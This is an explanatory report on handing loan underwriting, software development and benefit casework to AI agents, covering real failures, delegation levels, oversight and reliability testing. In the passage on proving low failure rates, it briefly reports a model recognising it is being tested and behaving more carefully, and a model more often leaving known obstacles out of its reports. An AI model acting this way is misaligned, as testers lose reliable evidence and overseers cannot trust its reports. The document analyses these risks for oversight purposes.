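# AI agents as loan underwriters, software developers and civil servants: what the jobs require and how the agents could be overseen

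## The three jobs and what handing one to an AI agent means

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps. It uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to choose the steps, and tools such as databases, email or code to carry them out. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes such systems as already widely used to produce software and conduct business. Lenders, software companies and governments could give agents some or all of the work of loan underwriters, software developers and civil servants. A loan underwriter decides whether an applicant gets credit and on what terms. A software developer changes programs that other people depend on. A civil servant applies the law to individual cases and advises ministers. In each job, a mistake can harm someone who had no say in whether a person or an agent did the work.

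### A refused loan, a faulty update and a stopped benefit

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who tried to buy building materials online in July 2015. He had no record of missed payments, and the lender never looked at his income. A scoring service had scored him on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, based on how often people in each group had poor credit records. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. When he asked for reasons, the company first replied that it did not have to give any. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year, and in April 2018 a tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros to enforce the order.

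The software case is much larger. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' Windows machines and receives frequent updates about new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definition introduced in February 2024 listed 21 input fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first releases all had a wildcard (a pattern that matches anything) in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July, a new file required a real comparison in that field. The program read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had passed the file because it was also built for 21 inputs.

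CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to the times given in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that the file had hit 8.5 million devices by then, Fortune (2024) reported. Emergency lines went down and hospitals delayed procedures. A month later, Fortune (2024) cited an estimate that the outage had cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

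The benefit case comes from Britain, where HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. From August 2025 it opened 23,794 enquiries into parents whose Home Office travel data suggested they might have moved abroad. It suspended their payments before asking them anything. *Families criticise the cost of fixing errors over child benefit* (O'Carroll, 2025) describes a mother, Sally, whose family never boarded their flight to Italy because one of the children had an epileptic seizure at the gate. About 16 months later, HMRC wrote to her that it was stopping her payments.

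HMRC knew that travel data could not prove where a person lived. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that in the pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs of a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. For the rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, so it judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The auditors estimate that 38% of the matches HMRC went on to investigate were ineligible. Another 59% proved eligible or dropped out once HMRC had brought back a payroll check.

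None of these errors came from an AI agent. The first came from a statistical score, the second from a file that engineers had written, and the third from a data match and the officials who acted on it. But they show what the jobs demand of whoever holds them. The applicant, the hospital patients and the parents had not chosen the methods that failed them. The errors also took a long time to come to light. CrowdStrike's mismatch lay dormant for five months, and HMRC changed its approach only in October, after claimants had begun to phone. Svea Ekonomi's method reached a tribunal because one applicant persisted. *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026), from the Finnish financial supervisor FIN-FSA, noted that some lenders still had not assessed their scoring criteria against equality law.

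In each case, somebody had to give an account afterwards. CrowdStrike published its analysis. HMRC's head apologised after members of Parliament called the suspensions "cavalier" (BBC, *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*). Finland's data protection authority ordered Svea Ekonomi to explain the logic of its automated decision to the person who had complained (EDPB, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*). The form of the account differs, though. A refused applicant or a claimant can ask for the reasons behind the decision in their own case, but a passenger stranded by a software crash has no such decision to ask about.

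| Job | Who bears the harm | How soon an error shows | Whether it can be reversed | Who checks the work now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan underwriter | The refused applicant; the lender and the borrower, if the borrower cannot repay | A bad loan shows when payments stop; a wrongful refusal may never show | The lender can reconsider, but the purchase may have fallen through | The lender's own staff; ombudsmen, tribunals and financial supervisors |
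| Software developer | Customers, and the people who rely on those customers | Within minutes once something triggers the fault, which may lie dormant for months | The company can withdraw the change, but not the damage done meanwhile | Colleagues and automated tests; outside reviewers, often only after a failure |
| Civil servant | The claimant's family; taxpayers, if money goes to ineligible people | Within weeks if claimants complain | Payments can resume; missed rent and new debts remain | Internal and national auditors; parliamentary committees |

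Wrongful refusals of credit are probably the hardest of these errors to see. A lender that turns away a reliable borrower never finds out that the borrower would have repaid, so an underwriter, whether human or AI, can keep making that mistake without it showing in the accounts.

### How an agent differs from a score or a rule

Banks and governments automated decisions long before language models existed, which raises the question of what an agent adds. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the less its developers specify its behaviour, the more it works towards goals, the more directly it affects the world, and the longer it can pursue a goal. An image classifier, which only labels pictures, has little. The paper does not count a language model on its own as an agent either, but the model becomes more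 like one when developers add software that gives it memory, planning and access to outside services.

Svea Ekonomi's score sits near the bottom of that range because it converted a few facts into points using the same calculation for everyone. HMRC's data match was simpler still. It picked out claimants whom the records showed as absent for more than a set number of weeks. An agent in the same office could read Sally's letter about the seizure, look up her payroll record, decide that it needed a note from the hospital, write to ask for one, and restore the payment. It would work from unstructured material, choose its own next step and change a live record. A department might want an agent for steps like the payroll check, which HMRC thought too complicated for temporary staff.

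This flexibility makes an agent's decisions harder to check. The Finnish score was a sum of points, so the tribunal could establish that a woman in the applicant's position would have got the loan. An agent has no table of points to inspect, and it may assess the next file in a different way.

Its failures also differ in that losses can build up over many small actions, with no single wrong output for a checker to catch. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an example in which Anthropic, an AI company, had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them, and at one point proposed to deliver goods in person in a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic repeated the trial months later with better models and better controls, and the results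 in its own offices improved substantially, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. These were small trials of 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail today.

### Degrees of delegation

Handing over a job is seldom all or nothing. Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines for decades: *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, which they name after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. Their scale describes a user and an agent at work on the user's own task. Where the harm falls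 on a third party, it matters more at what point the agent's output takes effect, and a scale for these jobs can follow that:

1. Drafting: the agent prepares material, and a person works out the decision.
2. Recommending: the agent proposes an outcome with reasons, and a person decides.
3. Deciding with approval: the agent settles the outcome and prepares the action, which waits until a person approves it.
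4. Deciding under watch: the agent's decisions take effect at once, while a person watches and can step in.
5. Deciding alone: the agent's decisions take effect, and people look at them afterwards, if at all.

An agent is recommending when it reads an applicant's bank statements and suggests a credit limit to an underwriter. An agent is deciding with approval when it fixes a bug and submits the fix as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer must review and accept before it joins the main body of code. An agent is deciding under watch when it suspends a benefit while officials monitor a screen of its recent actions.

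People in the field call an arrangement "human in the loop" if a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as in the first three degrees. They call the fourth degree, in which the agent acts by itself and a person can intervene, "human on the loop". *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives an example of each from medical research. In the human-in-the-loop example, a researcher reviews the patients an AI system has selected for a clinical trial. In the human-on-the-loop example, the system processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes the ones it cannot handle to a person.

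How much to delegate is a choice, and a more capable agent need not be given more autonomy. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action, while a weak one may run unattended on a simple task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds a five-level scale on the same idea. It marks an important change at the third level, where agents begin to act under supervision and "failures become actions rather than advice". On the scale above, this change falls between approval and watching. According to the paper, most real uses are likely to stay within its first three levels.

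An organisation can also move a system up the scale of authority without deciding to. In HMRC's pilot, a data match led an experienced official to look for evidence of a job. In the rollout, HMRC stopped a family's payments if a match survived some lighter checks. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had made this change at an operational level, without formally assessing the risk.

Some researchers doubt that either kind of loop suits agents. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a professor's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She gains nothing by delegating if she has to approve each item, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she sees harm after it has happened. They want people to put more of their effort into setting rules before the agent starts, including when it must stop and ask, and into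 inspection afterwards. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, similarly calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

The argument is conceptual, and it applies unevenly to the three jobs. A loan file ends in an approval or refusal and a pull request ends in a merge, and a person can hold back either one, however many steps the agent took to get there. The difficulty is greater for an agent that maintains a running computer system or answers claimants all day, because no single moment in that work is clearly the decision.

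### Oversight, accountability and verification

Discussions of AI agents often fail to distinguish between three safeguards, which are oversight, accountability and verification. Oversight means that authorised people or systems monitor an agent's work, correct it and can stop it. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, correct it if it is wrong and bear the consequences. Verification means establishing that a particular decision is correct, or that a system is correct often enough for the job.

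Suppose an agent refuses a woman's application for a car loan. The lender has only oversight if a supervisor watched the queue and could have stopped the agent, but didn't check the income figure in her file, and no one has to answer to her. It has only verification if an analyst recalculates her income a month later and finds that the refusal was right, but nobody could have stopped it at the time and nobody owes her an explanation. It has only accountability if the head of credit must explain the refusal and pay for any mistake, but no one watched the agent or checked the figure, so the decision may well be wrong.

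Real organisations show the same gaps. CrowdStrike's several layers of verification all missed the fault. HMRC had plenty of staff on its enquiries but no single senior official responsible for the scheme. Adding a person to the process does not by itself fill such gaps. Kandikatla and Radeljić repeat a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an opaque system takes the blame for failures they could not have prevented. The risk is greater if that person is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever the machine proposes.

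### The principal-agent problem

Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, who knows more about what is going on and may have different interests. A bank's directors, for example, do not see what the underwriter saw in the file, and the underwriter may want to earn a bonus for each loan or go home early. Principals respond by limiting what the agent may do, asking for reports and rewarding good results. Baum and colleagues argue that the same structure applies to AI agents, but the assumption that the agent has its own interests does not. An AI agent without such interests can still depart from what the principal wanted, because its training may have left it with dispositions that do not fit the task, or its behaviour may drift.

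That difference weakens several of the remedies that employers and the public rely on with human staff. A professional licence shows that a particular person has learned a trade, and that person's competence does not change overnight, but a supplier can replace the model inside an agent in an afternoon. The vending-machine trials also suggest that passing a test in one setting may be weak evidence of how an agent will perform in another.

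Dismissing an AI agent stops the harm, but there is little reason to expect the threat of dismissal to make it careful, as the threat of losing a salary does for an employee. A bank that withdraws a faulty model may also lose every copy that was deciding its loans, whereas dismissing one human underwriter leaves the rest of the department in place. Chan and colleagues note that users may find it hard to stop an agent when doing so would set off further failures or put them at a competitive disadvantage.

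An AI agent's mistakes can damage the reputations of its supplier and its employer. The agent itself can't be held personally liable, because it has no money to pay damages. Any claim has to be made against a person or a company, and liability law determines which.

Less formal remedies are also lost when an AI agent does the job. A manager can ask a new civil servant whether she sees why a rule matters, and correct her if she does not. Over the years she also learns the office's unwritten expectations. Baum and colleagues observe that an AI agent has no such professional upbringing, and a corrective conversation may not change how it behaves next time. The principal therefore has to write down in advance much of what a human employee would learn on the job, in a form that someone can later compare with what the agent did.

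The more bureaucratic remedies carry over better to agents: limits on what the agent may access, records of what it did, and audits by outsiders. Feng and colleagues also propose an "autonomy certificate", similar to a licence, which a third party would issue to an agent's developer. It would certify how far the agent acts without its user, but not whether it can tell a good loan from a bad one.

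## How reliable an agent would have to be

Suppliers usually report an agent's competence as an average, the share of test tasks it got right. This leaves out too much for lending, software and government work. An agent that is right 97% of the time might expose every applicant to the same small risk, or it might judge almost everyone else correctly and misjudge most self-employed applicants. A misspelt street name and a stopped benefit also count as one error each. And the average often comes from single, short tasks, whereas a loan file or a benefit claim takes many steps, and an error at any of them can spoil the result.

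### Small errors in a long file

Suppose a loan file takes 20 steps, such as finding the income figure in a bank statement, converting it to a monthly amount and comparing it with the lender's limit. Suppose also that the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The chance that the whole file is right is then 0.99^20, or about 82%, so nearly one file in five contains an error. At 99.9% accuracy per step, about 98% of files are entirely right. To get 99% of files entirely right, the agent would need about 99.95% accuracy per step.

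In practice, however, steps are rarely independent. A blurred scan or an unusual family arrangement can cause several mistakes in one file, while plain files go through without any. The same number of wrong steps then falls on fewer files, so more than 82% of files come out right. In the most extreme case, 1% of files are wrong at every step and the other 99% are perfect. Errors also carry forward, so if the agent misreads a salary at step three, every later sum that uses it will be wrong. This doesn't add to the number of wrong files, since that file was already wrong, but it can turn a small error into a refusal.

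Agents can also find and fix their own mistakes. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step fixes four errors in five, the rate falls to 0.2%, and about 96% of 20-step files are right. But it can't take back a letter it has sent, and if it has misunderstood a rule, it will probably misunderstand it again when it checks its work. So an employer learns more by testing whole files than by multiplying scores for single steps.

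### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how well they do longer tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish those tasks much faster.

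No bank would employ an underwriter who got half the files wrong, so the 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% horizon, and it is far shorter. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR reported horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to the forum user tdo in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours at 50%, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% figure as about four hours.

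METR reads both horizons off the same curve, which can be extended to stricter standards. At 99% success, it gives a horizon of about half a minute for GPT-5 and about ten minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. These are rough extrapolations, not METR's figures, and the shape of the curve is also open to doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Still, a model with a horizon of many hours may meet a strict standard only on very short tasks.

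The newest values are also the least certain. METR says on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

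METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the new results on 20 November. According to press coverage summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is less certain than the earlier ones because the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

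METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the earlier analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The source is a pseudonymous blog post, though its code is public. The results suggest that an employer can trust METR's chart to show that agents are improving quickly, but should be more careful about using it to decide which tasks an agent can do today.

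METR's tasks also differ from office work in ways that favour the models. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and very few penalise a single mistake. The same tasks can still show that one model is better than another, so Witkin goes too far when he concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance. But tasks that rarely penalise a single mistake are a poor guide to work in which one wrong figure can leave a family without its income.

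In its November update, METR tried to measure work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes some progress on the design task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to establish a trend. They matter most for the parts of a civil servant's job that consist of weighing arguments.

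AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do the staff's own work, and the results are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that apparently complete work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

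Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that the horizons people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster on familiar work. He also compares the company data with horizons that were inferred from a general capability score rather than measured directly by METR. Even so, both companies' figures are far below the extrapolated horizons, and their staff are using the agents on the kind of work for which the developers know them best.

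### The same case twice

A time horizon doesn't show whether a model has an even chance on every task of a certain length or always solves half of them and never the rest. To find out, testers repeat each task and report pass^k, the chance that k attempts all succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance on each attempt, independently of the others, three attempts all succeed 73% of the time and eight attempts 43% of the time. Developers often quote a more flattering number, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@3 is 99.9%.

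Two recent results show how far current models are from full consistency. In a test of work with spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which relays OpenAI's figures. One task was to work out what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. If all the questions were equally hard, an agent that answered 91% correctly on average would get the same pass^5. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, the best model solved 103 of 161 tasks on all three attempts. Several models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the leading models repeated their successes far more often.

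Repetition matters even though an agent would normally decide each file only once, because two claimants in the same circumstances are, in effect, two attempts at the same case. If one gets the benefit and the other doesn't, the office has treated someone unfairly, even if its average results are good. The claimants will also describe their circumstances in different words. Artificial Analysis therefore includes in its Decision Index a test of whether a model's decision stays the same when the tester reorders or rewords the options, or negates the question. A lender could run a similar test on its own files, for example by changing the order of the documents.

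### Tests built from professional work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, was an early attempt to test models on the products of real occupations, such as reports and spreadsheets. Professionals compared the models' work with that of human experts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers semiconductors and AI, argues that the test predates modern agents, because each prompt contains every detail the model needs. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, SemiAnalysis also points out that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks. OpenAI now has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than the previous model on GDPval v2, but an employer can't tell from such a gain how often the work was good enough.

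*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is a year old, and companies have since replaced the models several times.

SemiAnalysis released its own test, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. It covers eleven fields, including software, finance and law, and gives an agent up to eight hours per task in a simulated workplace. In one finance task, the agent has to search some 2,000 files for facts relevant to a fund's purchase of about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026).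 Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

These low scores need to be interpreted with care. SemiAnalysis blames safety filters for part of the shortfall, and GPT-6 Astra rises to first place when the three fields in which the filters operate are excluded. The 14 companies that supplied the tasks sell training data to AI developers, so they have a commercial reason to find work that models can't yet do. Assessing a buyout is also much harder than assessing a car loan. But the zeros are evidence that agents still fail when they have to find the facts for themselves in a large, disorderly set of files, and a complicated benefit claim involves a lot of that work.

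Scoring rules matter as much as the choice of tasks. IBTimes UK describes two tests that score mistakes differently. Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 professional assignments, has a measure that gives partial credit. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, one serious factual mistake, such as an invented citation, reduces the main score for that piece of work to zero. The legal test is closer to what a refused loan applicant would want, because a decision that gets the applicant's income wrong is still wrong even if the letter gets nine other facts right.

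None of these tests shows whether an agent can hold a job. GDPx deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Lee observes that tasks in real workplaces depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the work was done well. An underwriter also notices when this month's applications look odd, asks a colleague about a doubtful payslip, and hears about loans that went bad. A test that ends after eight hours includes little of this, and it can include few of the rare cases that an agent deciding thousands of files a week will meet regularly.

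### What it costs to prove a low failure rate

An agent that decides n cases without an error may have been lucky, so its true failure rate may still be above zero. When n is large, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is very close to 3/n.

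To support a claim that an agent fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, a department would therefore need about 30,000 cases without an error. If the agent made one error, the department would need about 47,000 cases. Benchmarks are much smaller. A perfect score on the 228 tasks in Fithian's analysis would show only that the failure rate was below about 1.3%, which allows up to 1,300 errors in 100,000 cases.

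Someone also has to know the right answer in every case. If an experienced official needs half an hour to check a file, checking 30,000 files takes 15,000 hours, or about nine years of one person's work. At the $51 per task that Tamindir gives for Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPx, running the agent on all 30,000 files would cost about $1.5 million, although an ordinary benefit file should cost much less than an eight-hour assignment.

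The bound holds only if the test cases resemble the live ones. If a department tests an agent on last year's claims and the law then changes, the 30,000 clean cases are weak evidence of how the agent will apply the new rules. The agent must also behave the same way in the test as it does at work. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, according to OpenAI's safety document, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its clean record overstates how well it will do afterwards.

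A model update raises the same problem, because the 30,000 cases are evidence only about the old model. The new model may be better overall but worse at something the job needs. In the same document, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 performed similarly to its predecessor on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That could be a serious step back for an office that relies on the agent to flag missing documents. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, also finds the new model very good at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but higher benchmark scores would not rule it out.

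An employer can run the new version on the same 30,000 files, whose answers have already been checked, and have people review only the answers that changed. This saves most of the labour, but the files become less useful if the developer has tuned the agent on them or if the caseload has changed. Changes to the agent's instructions or tools need the same test, since they can alter its decisions as much as a new model does.

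### Errors that fall on the same people

The calculations so far have treated all errors alike. Suppose the human staff of a benefits office get 3% of its 100,000 cases wrong, with the errors scattered at random. An AI agent gets only 1% wrong, but all its errors fall within one group of 2,000 people, perhaps those with irregular incomes.

| | Human staff | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions in 100,000 cases | 3,000 | 1,000 |
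| Wrong decisions in the group of 2,000 | about 60 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions among the other 98,000 | about 2,940 | 0 |
| Risk for a member of the group | 3% | 50% |

The agent makes a third as many errors as the staff, but it wrongs half the people in the group. An auditor who draws 500 cases at random will find about five errors by the agent and 15 by the staff, and may well recommend the agent. Only about ten of those cases come from the group, too few to stand out unless the auditor already suspects a problem. Even a random test of 30,000 cases would include only about 600 from the group. If the agent got all of those right, the 3/n bound on its error rate for the group would still be 0.5%, 50 times the bound for the whole caseload.

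Correlated errors are at least easier to put right. Once someone discovers the cause, the office can correct it and reopen 2,000 files, whereas finding 3,000 scattered human errors would mean checking all 100,000. How much this helps depends on how soon the office notices the problem. It may notice later than it would with scattered errors, which produce a steady trickle of complaints from all kinds of people, because correlated errors affect a small group whose members may be the least able to complain.

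The risk grows if several institutions use the same model. Suppose that three lenders each wrongly refuse 3% of good applicants, independently. The chance that all three refuse the same good applicant is about 1 in 37,000, so someone wrongly refused by one lender can try another. If all three use the same model and it misreads irregular income, an applicant refused by one for that reason will probably be refused by the others. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that when competing firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

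Using models from different suppliers may do less to prevent shared errors than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even across suppliers. The test questions were multiple choice, so they differ considerably from credit decisions. A financial supervisor would still have reason to ask which models its lenders use, because no single lender can see that its competitors are refusing the same people.

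### Comparison with human staff

One objection to such a strict standard is that people make mistakes too. Underwriters get tired, two officials can read the same rule differently, and nobody asks a new recruit to complete 30,000 cases without an error. People can also repeat the same error across many cases. When HMRC moved its payroll check to the end of the process, its staff suspended thousands of families' payments on the same weak evidence. Requiring an agent to be nearly perfect before anyone may use it could leave claimants with a human process that is worse than the agent.

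This is a good argument for comparing agents with people, but someone has to measure the people's errors as carefully as the agents'. METR's original analysis took its human times only from successful attempts. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%. The result also depends on which people are chosen, and Witkin objects that METR drew its human testers from a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers. A bank could make an agent look good by comparing it with new recruits, or bad by comparing it with its best underwriter on a quiet day.

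A fair trial would give the agent and the usual staff the same live cases with the same documents. Reviewers would then judge the decisions without knowing who had made them. Where reviewers disagree, as the experts on GDPval often did, the office should record a disagreement rather than an error. Refused loans have no repayment record, so reviewers can only judge the reasoning behind the refusal. The office would also need to report serious errors separately from trivial ones, and break both down by group, or it would miss the pattern in the table above.

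The trial should also compare whole processes. Human staff work with supervisors and appeals, and an agent would have its own reviewers, so the trial should measure the error rate after all these checks. The agent must also be compared with an alternative the office would really use. In HMRC's rollout, that was temporary staff who did no payroll check before payments stopped, so an agent that did the check only moderately well might still have been an improvement.

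## How an agent would underwrite a loan

An underwriter establishes the facts about an applicant, estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and decides whether the loan fits the lender's rules. Statistical models already do much of the estimating. An agent would mainly do the work around these models, such as reading documents, asking for missing ones and writing up the case. The amount of that work depends on the kind of loan.

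| Loan | What the lender looks at | Who or what usually decides now | Where an agent could do most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer credit, such as a card or car loan | A short form and a credit report, sometimes bank data | A score and a set of rules, often within seconds | Unusual cases that the rules pass to staff |
| Mortgage | Payslips, tax returns, bank statements, a valuation of the property | An automated underwriting system, and an underwriter who checks the documents | Comparing the documents with each other |
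| Corporate loan | Accounts, forecasts, contracts | Senior bankers or a credit committee, who read a written memo | Extracting figures and drafting the memo |

### One mortgage application, step by step

Suppose Leila, a nurse in the United States, applies for a mortgage of $280,000 on a house worth $350,000. She earns $6,000 a month, and her father has given her part of the down payment.

The lender first checks her identity and income. Statistical models already screen applications for signs of fraud. An agent could also compare her payslips with her application form, notice that the March payslip is missing and write to her for it. In *The Next Wave Arrives*, Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) list this kind of help with forms and documents among the uses that interest the financial industry. They interviewed people in banking, technology and government for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research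 centre.

The agent would next read Leila's bank statements. Each bank describes transactions in its own way, so simple software struggles to interpret them. Leila's statement shows $450 going to a friend every month. Her new mortgage payment of $1,900 and her car loan payment of $350 come to 37.5% of her monthly income. If the $450 repays a private loan, her debts come to 45%, and a lender with a limit of 43% would refuse her instead of approving her.

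Current models often get such questions wrong. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 47 questions that users had asked a working mortgage chatbot, together with synthetic bank statements and application forms. The best overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. When asked to list transactions of some kind, such as large deposits, it never missed one, but 37% of its answers included at least one wrong transaction. Some errors came from putting a transaction in the wrong category, and others from a false assumption, such as that all wire transfers are international. The paper also proposes a method for reducing these errors, which raised Gemini's score to 83.6%. Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company that employs some of the researchers, helped to fund the work.

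The lender then estimates the chance that Leila will repay. Researchers often grade such estimates by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), a standard machine-learning method called LightGBM reached 0.73, while three small language models reached 0.61 to 0.67. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. None beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method, when the data was in the default format.

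These were small or old language models, and current ones may do better. But a lender's scoring model is trained on the records of thousands of past borrowers, which a language model given only Leila's file doesn't have. It therefore makes sense to keep the scoring model and let the agent use it. In *CredWise* (2026), a conventional model estimates the risk of default, an agent finds the lending policy that applies, and a person oversees the result.

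The next step is to check the loan against policy rules. Leila's loan is 80% of the value of the house, and ordinary software can check that against a limit more reliably than an agent can. An agent is more useful for exceptions. If Leila took six months of unpaid leave to look after her mother, an underwriter might accept the gap in her income after seeing a letter from the hospital where she works.

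Agents still seem weak at this kind of judgement. When Toles and colleagues gave the models the underwriting guide of Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, accuracy stayed the same or fell. They think this is because the guide mostly covers procedure, not borderline cases such as a monthly payment to a roommate. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, attributed 85% of the strongest agents' failed attempts to misreading or poor professional judgement, and only 13% to errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. In one case, an agent had a company repay its debt only from cash, leaving an agreed credit line unused.

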